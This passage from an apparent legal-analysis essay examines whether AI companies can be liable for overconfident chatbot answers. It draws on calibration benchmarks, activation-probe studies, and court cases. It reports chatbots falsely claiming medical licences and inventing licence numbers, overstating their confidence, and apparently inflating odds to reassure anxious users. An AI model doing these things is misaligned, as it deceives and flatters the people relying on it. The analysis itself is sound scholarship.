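A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that benchmarks AI models, launched a test of this in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, on the reasoning that a test with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models to guess. The subjects include law and health. In October 2026 the firm removed questions that had become too easy. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines a "hallucination rate" as

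wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly, and gives the share it answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports late-October rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports mid-November rates for OpenAI's newer models of 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. On the earlier set of questions, the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026), so OpenAI's rate dropped sharply and then rose somewhat.

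The rate is the percentage of questions a model answered wrongly, out of those it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 of every 100 questions correctly, and its 11% rate means it gave wrong answers to about 5 of the other 42. Claude Opus 5.5 had a 50% rate and a net score of 48, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Together, these figures imply about 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. Claude therefore answered more questions correctly. But leaving partial answers aside, about 79% of its answers were right, compared with about 93% of Gemini's, because Gemini more often gave no answer when it lacked the right one.

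This rate also doesn't measure calibration, because the formula doesn't include any stated probability. Two assistants that each decline 20 of 100 questions and get 60 of the other 80 right would both have a rate of 20 out of 40, or 50%. The rate would be the same even if one said it was 75% sure of every answer, which matches its accuracy exactly, and the other said it was 99% sure, which is overconfident by 24 percentage points.

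A high rate can even go with excellent answers. An assistant that gets 95 questions right, gets 4 wrong and declines 1 has a rate of 80%, but 96% of its answers are correct, so it could accurately tell users that it is 96% sure. An enforcer who quoted the 59% figure for GPT-6.2 Astra as proof of overconfident statements would therefore be misreading it. The figure is good evidence that the model often gives an answer when it should have admitted that it did not know. If such an answer comes without a hedge, nothing in it distinguishes it from a correct one.

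### Signals inside the model

Several researchers have asked whether a model contains better information about its likely errors than its stated confidence reflects. At each layer of its processing, a language model represents text as a long list of numbers called activations. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, searched these activations for a signal of accuracy and a signal of stated confidence. They studied small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

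To find the accuracy signal, the researchers had a model answer each question 50 times and recorded the share of correct answers. They then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict that share. The activations came from the moment before the model began its answer, and the prompt did not mention confidence. In one Qwen model, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.80 with the actual share. A second probe, fitted to the figures the model gave when asked only for its confidence, predicted those figures even better.

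The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of possible activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For the two probes it stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so changing the activations along the accuracy probe's direction would barely change the predicted confidence figure. Probes at right angles might still pick up related information, so Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for each signal. These were about as far apart as randomly chosen sets.

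The relationship between confidence and accuracy was worse when the model had to solve the problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, as an assistant does when it answers a user's question and says how sure it is. The researchers compared the difference in activations between high and low confidence with the difference between high and low accuracy. The similarity between these differences reached +0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when it did both, which means that the features associated with high confidence were partly those associated with wrong answers.

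*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) found a similar gap in Gemma 3 4B, a still smaller model. On 1,000 trivia questions, the model stated close to maximum confidence 98% of the time and was right 57% of the time. The paper also measured how well different signals separated right answers from wrong ones, using the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip. The model's stated confidence scored 0.554, and a probe of its activations scored 0.805.

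Miao and Ungar conclude that a model "knows" (their quotation marks) when it is likely to be wrong but fails to express that knowledge in its stated confidence. They have some evidence for the second part of this claim. When they used the accuracy probe to decide how far to push a model's activations up or down, its stated confidence came much closer to its actual accuracy. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced Mistral's expected calibration error from 0.351 to 0.033.

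The experiments show that the activations contain information about likely errors and that someone with the right tool can extract it, but they don't show that the model "knows" it is likely to be wrong. The researchers built the tool using an answer key that the model didn't have. Similarly, a blood sample can contain clear evidence of an illness that the patient knows nothing about. Nothing in these results suggests that the model forms a belief that it is probably wrong and then hides it from the user. The measures that Gani and colleagues compared also agreed poorly with one another, so a model may have no single internal confidence that it could report.

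The results also come from small models answering questions with checkable answers, and Miao and Ungar leave open whether they hold for larger models. Even if they do, the accuracy probe predicts whether the model will answer correctly, and a probe of that kind would not reveal a tenant's chance of winning in court. The results bear on what the company could have found out, though they don't decide liability under Section 5. A company could run such a test because it has access to its own model's activations, which users and outside researchers usually lack.

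### Forecasts, law and medicine

The tenant and the user with the rash asked about events in the world, and few of the tests above resemble their questions. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study that comes closer. In 2025, Trent Cash, Danny Oppenheimer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a comparison of people with four chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini (earlier called Bard), Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. The tasks included predicting the winners of American football games and Academy Awards, answering trivia questions and identifying hand-drawn sketches. Participants estimated their performance before and after each task.

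People and chatbots performed about equally well on the trivia and the sketches, and both tended to overestimate beforehand how well they would do. Only the people tended to correct their estimates afterwards. Cash gives the example of people who expect 18 right answers, get 15, and then estimate that they got about 16. The chatbots' estimates, if anything, became more overconfident. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches (50%), identified fewer than one on average (about 5%), and then estimated that it had identified more than 14 (72%).

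Gemini's result on the sketches is an extreme case. ChatGPT-4 identified an average of 12.5 of the 20, about as many as people did, and Sonnet was generally less overconfident than the other chatbots. The study also does not describe current products, because the researchers gathered their data over two years with the versions available at the time.

Cash thinks it may be a good idea for users who doubt an answer to an important question to ask the assistant how sure it is. If the assistant reports low confidence, that is a good reason to distrust the answer. But a chatbot that raises its estimate of its own performance after doing badly will not reliably report low confidence, so a high figure is a much weaker reason to trust the answer.

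Oppenheimer also distinguishes questions an assistant can look up from those it can't. He says a chatbot asked for the population of London would have searched the web and been both right and justifiably sure. The researchers chose future events and ambiguous drawings partly because no search would settle them. The tenant's assistant likewise can look up the law on deposits, and perhaps a recovery rate, but not the ruling in his case.

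Research on legal questions has mostly tested whether models get the law right. Bittel cites a 2024 study in which language models gave false information in response to 69% to 88% of legal queries. Those models are long out of date. The LegalBench scores of 76% and 82%, from small models that anyone can download, give a better idea of more recent systems, though the questions are different. Neither result measures how well models estimate the odds of winning. A model could correctly state the rule on who must prove damage to a flat and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often tenants win under it, because that depends on evidence, judges and how many landlords turn up.

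ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark of clinical questions by Testoni and Calixto as evidence that calibration varies significantly between domains. If so, a company can't use good calibration in arithmetic to support a confidence figure about a rash. Results on clinical questions would also need careful interpretation, because most such questions describe the relevant findings and have an agreed answer. A worried user describes a rash in his own words and may leave out a detail that a doctor would have asked about. If the assistant then states 90% confidence based on that incomplete description, a test on exam questions would not show how often such figures are wrong.

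### From test questions to users' questions

In most of these measurements, a researcher told the model to give a confidence figure. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also explained what 25, 50 and 100 should mean. In ordinary conversation nobody supplies a scale, and the assistant volunteers "85%" or "you have a strong case" in some replies but not others. A test that demands a number every time will exaggerate the errors users encounter if the assistant offers odds mainly when a question is easy, but may understate them if it does so mainly when an anxious user presses for reassurance. Benchmarks in which every answer has a number can't show which is true.

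The wording of the prompt can also affect how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. In Miao and Ungar's experiments, the relation between the two reversed depending on whether the model had to solve the problem in the same reply. Gemma's almost constant near-certainty came from a minimal prompt that asked for an answer and a percentage. A company and an enforcer could each object that the other's prompt had determined whether the model appeared overconfident.

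Researchers often test different versions of AI systems from the ones consumers use. ffrench-Constant and colleagues reached the models through the programming interfaces that companies sell to developers. A consumer app may add its own instructions, web search and a memory of earlier conversations, any of which could change how sure the assistant sounds. The models also change every few months. The calibration tests described here cover models that are no longer the newest, and the autumn 2026 figures for the newest models measure only how often they guess.

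Outcomes are also hard to obtain. Some deposit disputes end without a ruling, and a harmless rash usually leaves no record. Cases that went wrong are more likely to be recorded, so a collection of complaints would make almost any assistant look overconfident.

An enforcer would therefore need its own evidence about the tenant's 85% figure. It could give the consumer version of the app the facts of decided cases, worded as tenants would word them, without asking for a number. It could then record how often the app gives odds and how those odds compare with the rulings.

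## When an assistant's answer counts as the company's own claim

The first premise of the argument for liability is that the company itself claimed 85%. Complete records of the odds an assistant gave to tenants and of how their cases ended could show that the figure was too high, but not that the company had claimed it. An enforcer could look for a claim by the company in its advertising, in the standards it publishes for its model's behaviour, or in the assistant's answer. Deception law plainly covers advertising and arguably covers published standards. Whether it covers the answer is contested, and the tenant's case depends mostly on the answer.

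### From advertisements to answers

If a company advertises an assistant that "tells you when it isn't sure", and the assistant sounds equally sure of everything, the advertisement is false. Even the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that warns against excessive regulation of AI, told the FTC in 2026 that it may bring careful, fact-specific cases over false or misleading marketing. But such cases only reach companies that make claims about their assistants in marketing, and the tenant may never have seen an advertisement.

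Some companies also publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec both say the models should be candid about uncertainty. A promise can count as a representation without appearing in an advertisement. The FTC has long brought deception cases against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies, which few consumers read.

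A standard for a model's behaviour is harder to break than a privacy policy. "We do not sell your data" is false if the company sells the data, but "We want our model to convey how uncertain it is" is true as long as the company wants that, however badly the model does. An enforcer would have to find an implied claim in the standard, for example that the company trains its model to meet it and has come reasonably close. That argument would be strongest against a company that left the standard unchanged on its website even though its own tests kept showing that its assistant was 20 points too confident.

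ICLE accepts that published policies could in principle mislead consumers, and that the FTC may investigate whether companies honour their concrete representations. It doubts that the existing policies promise much, because the same companies warn that their models make mistakes. OpenAI has stated that "accuracy will never reach 100%". But that warning does not conflict with a promise to be candid about uncertainty. Candour matters most when an answer may be wrong, so a company could be open about its error rate and still break the promise.

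The tenant read the "85%" but probably not the advertising or the standard. The FTC's 1983 definition of deception does not require a representation to be an advertisement or to have been written by a person. ICLE nonetheless thinks that mere disagreement with the accuracy of a particular response would not ordinarily establish a violation. US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's words count as its operator's, and the most detailed reasoning on the question comes from Germany.

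### Rulings on companies' own chatbots

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, the cosmetic treatment company whose chatbot had answered a user's questions about its two doctors. The user asked whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and the chatbot said they were and offered an appointment. When the user asked for their exact title, the chatbot gave one that does not exist.

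Aesthetify defended itself much as an AI company might defend the 85%. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, using statistical probabilities, so no human decided what any particular answer would say. It also said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on text from Aesthetify's website, which did not contain the error.

The court replied that a company can act through technical means. It relied on a 2021 decision about software that drew up contracts from customers' entries. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had treated the contracts as the work of the company behind the software, although no employee took part in producing them. The Hamm judges acknowledged that this software assembled passages people had written in advance, which a chatbot may not do, but they thought the difference unimportant. Aesthetify had chosen to put the chatbot on its website and could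 control its answers. The judges inferred this control from the company's response to a consumer association's complaint. Aesthetify had the chatbot reprogrammed to answer neutrally when asked about specialist titles, and added a filter that blocked the German word for "specialist".

Companies sometimes have only a limited duty to prevent wrongdoing by others who use their services, as an online marketplace does with its sellers. The court held that this limit did not apply because the chatbot was Aesthetify's own means of communication, not a third party. It added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the more lenient rule, because patients were bound to ask about the doctors' qualifications and the company could easily have prevented the false answers before launch. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final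 in June 2026.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount after his trip, which contradicted another page on the airline's website. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate him for negligent misrepresentation.

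DLA Piper suggests that these decisions may be part of a trend towards holding companies effectively strictly liable for what chatbots say on their websites. That slightly overstates the Canadian case, which depended on whether the airline had taken reasonable care. Neither decision binds an American court, but the German reasoning would fit Section 5 fairly well because it depends on the company's control over the chatbot rather than on any intent to mislead.

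California's AB 316, enacted in 2025, restricts the autonomy defence in civil actions over harm allegedly caused by an AI system. A defendant that "developed, modified, or used" the system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. As DLA Piper notes, the defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault. If the tenant sued a company, it could therefore argue that he would have refused his landlord's offer anyway, or that he was careless to rely on a chatbot.

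AB 316 removes a defence, but it does not make the AI's words the company's claim, so a plaintiff who alleges deception must still show that the company made a misleading representation. The statute also governs defences in lawsuits over harm, not the meaning of Section 5, so the FTC could cite it only as a sign of how lawmakers view the issue.

### The company's services and the user's affairs

Air Canada's chatbot described Air Canada's fares, and Aesthetify's described Aesthetify's doctors, but a general assistant mostly discusses matters unrelated to the company that made it. This difference is an AI company's best argument against extending the two decisions to general assistants. Customers reasonably assume that an airline's chatbot speaks for the airline about fares, because the airline sets them. The airline also has the correct answer on file. The maker of a general assistant knows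 nothing about the tenant's landlord, and a reasonable tenant wouldn't think it did.

Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), asks whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. A library that lends a book of bad legal advice has not given the advice itself, because the claims in the book are its author's. But the tenant's 85% has no other author, because the assistant produced it in response to his description of his lease and flat. Tax software is a closer comparison. It produces a statement about the customer's own affairs, the amount of tax owed, without any employee of the software company seeing it. If the software consistently understated the tax, the company could hardly say that the figure was the customer's own.

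The subject of a statement therefore affects how much control the company has over it, but does not settle who made it. Aesthetify could prevent its chatbot's error by blocking one word. An AI company cannot anticipate every question about every lawsuit, and cannot reasonably be expected to know the right odds for each. But a charge of overconfidence concerns a pattern across many answers, over which the company has more influence. It can instruct or train its assistant not to give percentages for lawsuits, to give lower ones, or to say what they are based on. The control that mattered in Hamm was over how the chatbot answered a type of question, and AI companies have at least some of that control.

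German law also requires the statement to be connected to the company's trade. A false title followed by an offer of an appointment clearly meets this requirement. The tenant's estimate is connected in a different way, because answering such questions is the service the company provides.

Some statements of confidence are about the company's own product. When an assistant says it is 90% sure of a filing deadline, the 90% describes a quality of the service, much as a fare is part of an airline's service. The company is also better placed than anyone to measure it. The Hamm and Air Canada decisions therefore support attributing that 90% to the company more strongly than they support attributing the tenant's 85% to it, since the 85% is mainly about a court case.

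### Pending cases in the United States

*Craddock v. OpenAI* is the American suit closest to a complaint about overconfidence. The owner of a bridal design business filed it in a federal court in California on 7 July 2026. According to Daily Journal, she bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025 and used it to draft confidentiality agreements that she sent to manufacturers. She alleges that the agreements were incomplete or inconsistent, and that ChatGPT led her to believe she had stronger legal protection than she did. She says in the complaint that she reasonably expected "materially accurate, non-deceptive, and appropriately qualified output".

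She bases this expectation on the fact that OpenAI presents ChatGPT as an assistant and sells access to it. If a court accepted that argument, it would not have to treat every answer as OpenAI's claim. By selling the service, OpenAI would have implied that answers would come with the qualifications they needed, and unqualified answers would be evidence that this implied claim was false. The tenant could similarly argue that a company offering an assistant for everyday questions implies that the assistant has some basis for any odds it gives. The enforcer would still have to prove what users took the sale to imply, but that may be easier than proving that a company speaks through its model.

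The plaintiff also makes the bolder argument that OpenAI is bound by contracts she asked ChatGPT to sign. In July 2025, during a session that lasted from midnight until 5 a.m., she asked it to promise to tell the truth and keep her information confidential, and it produced what it called a binding electronic signature. A court could reject this claim and still accept the one about deception, because committing a company to a contract depends on having the authority to do so, while a statement can mislead customers even if nobody authorised it. She is also suing for misrepresentation, failure to warn and violations of California and Colorado consumer protection laws. The court assigned the case to Magistrate Judge Alex Tse, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026.

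A suit described in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* resembles the example of the rash. A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, and that he delayed seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In another case, an insurer accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence because ChatGPT allegedly gave a woman faulty advice that led her to breach a settlement. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the judge in May to end the suit, arguing that the insurer should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions. On that argument, users are responsible for the output once they act on it. This has some force when a user files a motion in court, since the user is then making claims to someone else, but much less when the user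 is the person who was misled.

Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets people converse with customisable characters, concerns a more blatant falsehood. According to Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, an investigator found a character called Emilie described as "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told Emilie that he felt sad, empty and tired, and the character mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she was licensed in Pennsylvania, the character said yes and gave an invalid licence number. By mid-April users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

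The state attributes Emilie's words to the company, alleging that Character Technologies itself practised medicine unlawfully by allowing the character to hold itself out as a licensed doctor. But the suit's only count is under the Medical Practice Act, which does not require proof that anyone was injured. A victory would therefore support the first premise without deciding whether the answers were deceptive under consumer protection law. Levy (2026) reports in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* that the company declined to comment on the suit, but said in a statement that it uses disclaimers to tell users to treat everything a character says as fiction.

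That reply is somewhat persuasive for a site built around role play, but it would not help the tenant's company, because nobody presents an estimate of a tenant's odds as fiction.

Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration announced that it was also seeking a preliminary injunction, but no ruling appears to have been reported. Character.AI has since entered bankruptcy proceedings. *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes a 14 October filing in which several states asked for consumer protections in any sale of the business. Pennsylvania's suit may therefore end without a decision on whether a chatbot's statements count as its operator's own claims. Florida's broader suit against OpenAI is also unresolved.

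### The First Amendment objection

Even if a US court attributed the 85% to the company, the company could argue that the First Amendment protects it. ICLE argues for such protection. It says AI companies exercise editorial judgement when they choose the training material, determine how their models process it and set policies for the output, and it regards the answers as an expressive product. It compares the answers to social media feeds, whose curation the Supreme Court treated as protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), and to search results, which one federal court called opinions about the significance of websites.

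A false answer does not automatically lose this protection. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), which concerned a man who falsely claimed to hold the Congressional Medal of Honor, a plurality of the Supreme Court refused to recognise a general exception for false statements. The government may still punish particular kinds of false statements, such as fraud and defamation. ICLE warns that if the FTC judged whether individual answers were accurate enough, it would have to determine the truth of a potentially vast number of them.

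Much depends on whether the answer is commercial speech, which is mostly advertising and gets less constitutional protection. Courts often define commercial speech as speech that proposes a transaction, and "You have an 85% chance of getting your deposit back" does not propose one. The tenant's subscription fee would not change this, just as charging for a novel does not make it an advertisement. Under this test, the answer would probably get more protection than the company's marketing.

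Full protection could change what an enforcer has to prove. Under Section 5, the company's intent is irrelevant. ICLE stresses that a false statement alone does not establish fraud, and that common-law fraud generally requires the speaker to know the statement is false or misleading. If a court allowed action against the 85% figure only as a kind of fraud, the enforcer might have to show that the company knew its assistant was overconfident. The company's own calibration tests would then be relevant to whether it was liable at all, not only to whether it had to pay money.

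One reply is that an AI system's output may not be speech under the First Amendment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued after her 14-year-old son, who had been talking with a Character.AI chatbot, killed himself. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" (Calvert, 2026, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*). She also allowed the argument that the app is a product subject to product liability law, according to *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026).

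The ruling is weak support for an enforcer, because the judge was not prepared to hold at an early stage that output is speech but did not rule that it isn't. Calvert argues that the First Amendment does protect chatbot output. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, by the free speech organisation FIRE, criticises the judge's constitutional analysis as cursory. The judge later refused to allow an immediate appeal, and in January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle, so the case is unlikely to produce an appellate ruling on the question.

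A device can mislead without anyone speaking. A petrol pump that displays 40 litres after delivering 35 deceives the driver, and the oil company could not defend the reading as protected expression. The pump is a counterexample to an argument a company might draw from *Garcia* in its defence, that output cannot be a claim if it isn't speech. If a court regards an assistant as a product, it could treat the 85% much like the pump's reading, though the comparison works better for the assistant's estimates as a whole than for any single one.

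Another reply is that even if the output is speech, it is not automatically entitled to protection. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, makes this point in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. ICLE's worry about officials deciding what is true also applies less to an overconfidence case than to most, because an enforcer who compares 1,000 estimates with 1,000 court outcomes does not have to take sides in any dispute of opinion. An order would still regulate what the assistant tells people. A court that gave the answers full protection would ask whether a narrower remedy would be enough, such as a short statement next to the number about what it is based on.

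The First Amendment objection also makes it harder for a company to deny the first premise, that the assistant's answer is the company's own claim. ICLE's argument depends on the answers being products of the company's editorial judgement. If they are, the company can hardly say it had nothing to do with the 85%. A company could avoid this problem by relying instead on its users' right to receive information, which ICLE also invokes and which does not depend on who the speaker is. That argument is awkward in a deception case, because an accurate estimate, or no estimate and a frank explanation of why, would have informed the tenant better.

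### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a forum is generally not liable when a user's post misstates the odds of winning a lawsuit. The protection does not cover information that the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

An AI company could argue that its model only recombines what other people wrote. Some of the figures in the training text may have come from lawyers and tenants on forums, but none of those people gave this tenant an 85% chance on these facts. The argument is stronger when the assistant quotes a web page and attributes the figure to it, since the page's author provided that information, than when the assistant adopts the figure as its own estimate of the tenant's chances.

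The Character.AI case shows how a single conversation can mix text written by a user with text generated by the AI system. According to the law firm Dechert, a user created the character Emilie. If that user wrote the words "Doctor of psychiatry", the company could claim protection for displaying them. The invalid licence number appeared later, in reply to the investigator's question, and there is no sign that Emilie's creator had supplied it.

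A company that relies on Section 230 has to argue that the information came from someone else, while one that claims editorial protection has to argue that it shaped the answer itself. These arguments can be compatible, because *Moody* protected the curation of other people's posts. But an AI company's model composes new sentences rather than selecting other people's words. The more the company emphasises its influence over the model's answers, the harder it will be to present those answers as information from others. Courts have not settled how Section 230 applies to generated text.

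### Harder cases

Many people use an assistant for free, but this probably makes little difference to whether its answer counts as the company's claim. Pennsylvania's investigator used a free Character.AI account, and the state's theory does not depend on a sale. A free service is still part of commerce, since companies use free versions to attract subscribers. Character.AI, for example, offers a free basic version and a premium plan for $9.99 a month. Payment matters more to who can sue. Some state consumer protection acts protect only people who buy or lease something, so a tenant with a free account might have to leave the matter to the FTC or his attorney general. He would also lack one of the grounds in *Craddock*, where the plaintiff relies partly on having bought her subscription.

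An assistant's answer is much easier to classify when it promotes its maker's own upgrade. Suppose it tells the tenant, "On the premium plan, my answers about tenancy law are right 95% of the time." This statement describes the company's product and proposes a purchase, so it is close to the Hamm case and would very likely count as commercial speech. The fact that the model improvised the sentence would not help the company, just as it did not help Aesthetify. A mixed answer is harder to classify. Suppose the assistant says, "You have an 85% chance of winning, and the premium plan can draft your claim for you." The odds are about the tenant's affairs, but they also help sell the upgrade, because a tenant who expects to win has more reason to pay for a claim form. A court could reasonably treat the whole answer as part of a sales pitch.

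Companies often put their names on assistants that run on another company's model. A tenants' advice service, for example, might use a model from OpenAI or Google. The tenant reads the 85% as the service's estimate, and the service would struggle to shift the blame to its supplier. Having a contractor build the chatbot did not help Aesthetify in Hamm, and AB 316 applies to those who use an AI system as well as those who develop it. The service can't inspect the model's activations, but it can test the assistant on old cases before offering it to the public.

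The supplier's position is less clear. The tenant may not know the supplier exists, so it is hard to say what the supplier conveyed to him, although it may have made claims about the model to the advice service. Responsibility should probably depend on where the overconfidence came from. If the service told the model to be encouraging and always give a percentage, the service largely caused the inflated odds. If the service passed on the tenant's question unchanged, the supplier's training is a better explanation. An enforcer would want to run the same questions through the supplier's model with and without the service's instructions.

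Finally, some users insist on a number. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* (White, 2026) describes how a reporter for the news organisation Spotlight PA tried to reproduce the state's findings on other companion and role-playing sites. He chose a ready-made doctor character, or wrote a description to generate one where necessary, and asked it to diagnose made-up symptoms. Chatbots on five sites claimed to be licensed in Pennsylvania and gave false licence numbers when prompted. The companies could say that he got the fiction he asked for. In Hamm, the questions about Aesthetify's doctors had been neutral, so the court expressly left open whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with a slanted question.

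For stated confidence, it makes sense to ask which parts of the answer the user chose. A tenant who writes "just give me a percentage" has chosen the form of the answer, but the assistant still chooses the number, such as 85%. If he writes "tell me I have at least an 80% chance", he has chosen the number too, and the company claims very little by repeating it. The question is harder when a worried tenant says that he can't afford to lose and needs to know he will be all right. If the assistant then raises its estimate from 60% to 85%, his message influenced the figure, but he didn't ask for a higher one and can't know that he got it.

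## Whether a probability is a statement of fact or an opinion

Even if a court agrees that the 85% is the company's own claim, the company can still argue that the figure is only an opinion about how a small claims judge will rule, and that opinions can't be false. The strength of that argument depends on what "you have an 85% chance of getting your deposit back" means.

### Three readings of one sentence

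On the frequency reading, the sentence means that about 85 of every 100 tenants in this tenant's position get their deposits back. It is false if the real share is well below that, such as 620 of 1,000, even if the speaker is sincere. People can still argue to some extent about which tenants count as being in his position, which is the reference class problem.

On the belief reading, the speaker is reporting how strongly she expects the tenant to win. A solicitor who privately puts his chances at 60% but tells him 85% to keep him as a client has misreported her belief, even if he wins. If she sincerely believes they are 85%, her report is true even if most of her clients lose.

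On the evidence reading, the sentence implies that the speaker has evidence for 85% rather than 60% or 95%, such as court statistics or experience of similar disputes. It is false if the speaker has no such evidence. A made-up figure would fail this test even if 85% of such tenants won.

The wording of a probability favours some readings over others. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) compared statements like "I am 90% sure" with statements like "I think there is a 90% chance". When listeners heard both kinds of statement about the same events, "sure" suggested that the speaker had a feeling of knowing about the particular case, while "chance" suggested that the speaker had considered how often such things happen. The tenant's assistant used the language of chance, which fits the frequency reading, and left out "I think". The experiments were about human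 speakers, though, and people may interpret a machine's statements differently.

A reasonable tenant could take the sentence in all three ways at once. A seller is liable for a false meaning even when another reasonable meaning is true, so an enforcer can win on any one of the three.

### How the FTC treats opinions

In its 1983 statement on deception, the FTC said it generally would not bring advertising cases over subjective claims, such as those about taste, feel, appearance and smell. It said the same of "correctly stated opinion claims", but only "if consumers understand the source and limitations of the opinion". The tenant may well understand neither, since the answer on his screen looks the same whatever the 85% is based on.

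The statement then lists when the FTC will act on a claim phrased as an opinion:

- the speaker does not honestly hold it;
- it misrepresents the holder's qualifications, or the basis of the opinion;
- the recipient reasonably interprets it as an implied statement of fact.

Any one of these conditions is enough. The honesty condition matches the belief reading, and the condition about the basis matches the evidence reading. The last condition covers the frequency reading if a reasonable tenant takes the 85% as a fact about cases like his. An assistant would misrepresent its qualifications if it introduced the figure with "in my years of handling tenancy disputes".

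The FTC borrowed its definition of an opinion from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Torts*. An opinion expresses only the maker's belief, "without certainty, as to the existence of a fact", or a judgement about matters such as quality or value. A statement that the tenant has an 85% chance of winning expresses uncertainty about the result of his case, and a company would argue that this makes it an opinion. But the statement expresses no doubt about the odds themselves, and neither does "this die has a one in six chance of landing on six".

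An endnote to the statement makes expert opinions easier to challenge. Consumers can generally rely on an expert's opinion at common law, so the FTC generally treats a representation of expert opinion as a representation of fact. It is unclear whether an assistant counts as an expert for this purpose. A company that markets its assistant for legal questions, or lets it sound like a lawyer, would find it harder to deny that the assistant counts as an expert than a company whose assistant regularly explains that it is not a lawyer.

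Sayyed argues that the FTC should be more cautious with AI and confine itself to representations that someone can verify. He points out that people ask assistants about marriages, persuasive essays and contested history, where there is no single best answer for the agency to find. His limit would exclude "there's an 80% chance you'll be happier if you leave", because there is no agreed way to count the successes. The tenant's odds would still be covered, because someone can check whether he recovered his deposit and how many tenants recovered theirs after hearing the same figure.

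### Puffery

The FTC generally doesn't challenge puffery, which is praise so vague or so plainly exaggerated that ordinary consumers don't take it seriously. In its 1972 *Pfizer* decision, the Commission described puffery as the kind of claim that neither the Commission nor the consumer would expect to be documented. Sayyed counts slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery.

The tenant's 85% has little in common with such a slogan. He asked for it as information, it does not praise anything, and it can be checked against court records across many cases. Someone exaggerating harmlessly would also be unlikely to choose such a specific number. But people sometimes use numbers for emphasis. If an assistant tells nervous job applicants "you are 100% going to smash this interview", few will take it as an estimate.

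Vague words can also stop being puffery when they support a more definite claim. The FTC rejected a company's argument that calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery, because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and would make consumers more likely to believe those claims. By the same reasoning, "your case is really strong" may be too vague to challenge alone, but it makes an 85% probability in the next sentence more believable.

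Companies have had mixed success in calling their general assurances puffery. In the US government's fraud case against the rating agency S&P, a court rejected that defence for the agency's public statements about its independence and objectivity, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Rating Agency S&P’s “Puffery” Defense Rejected in U.S.’s Landmark Fraud Case* (2013). A Delaware ruling described in Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) suggests that claims about what an AI product can do may not be puffery either, at least when a company makes them to attract investment. A promise that an assistant "tells you how sure it is" is closer to these assurances than to a slogan about having an expert in your pocket.

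### Odds, estimates and ratings

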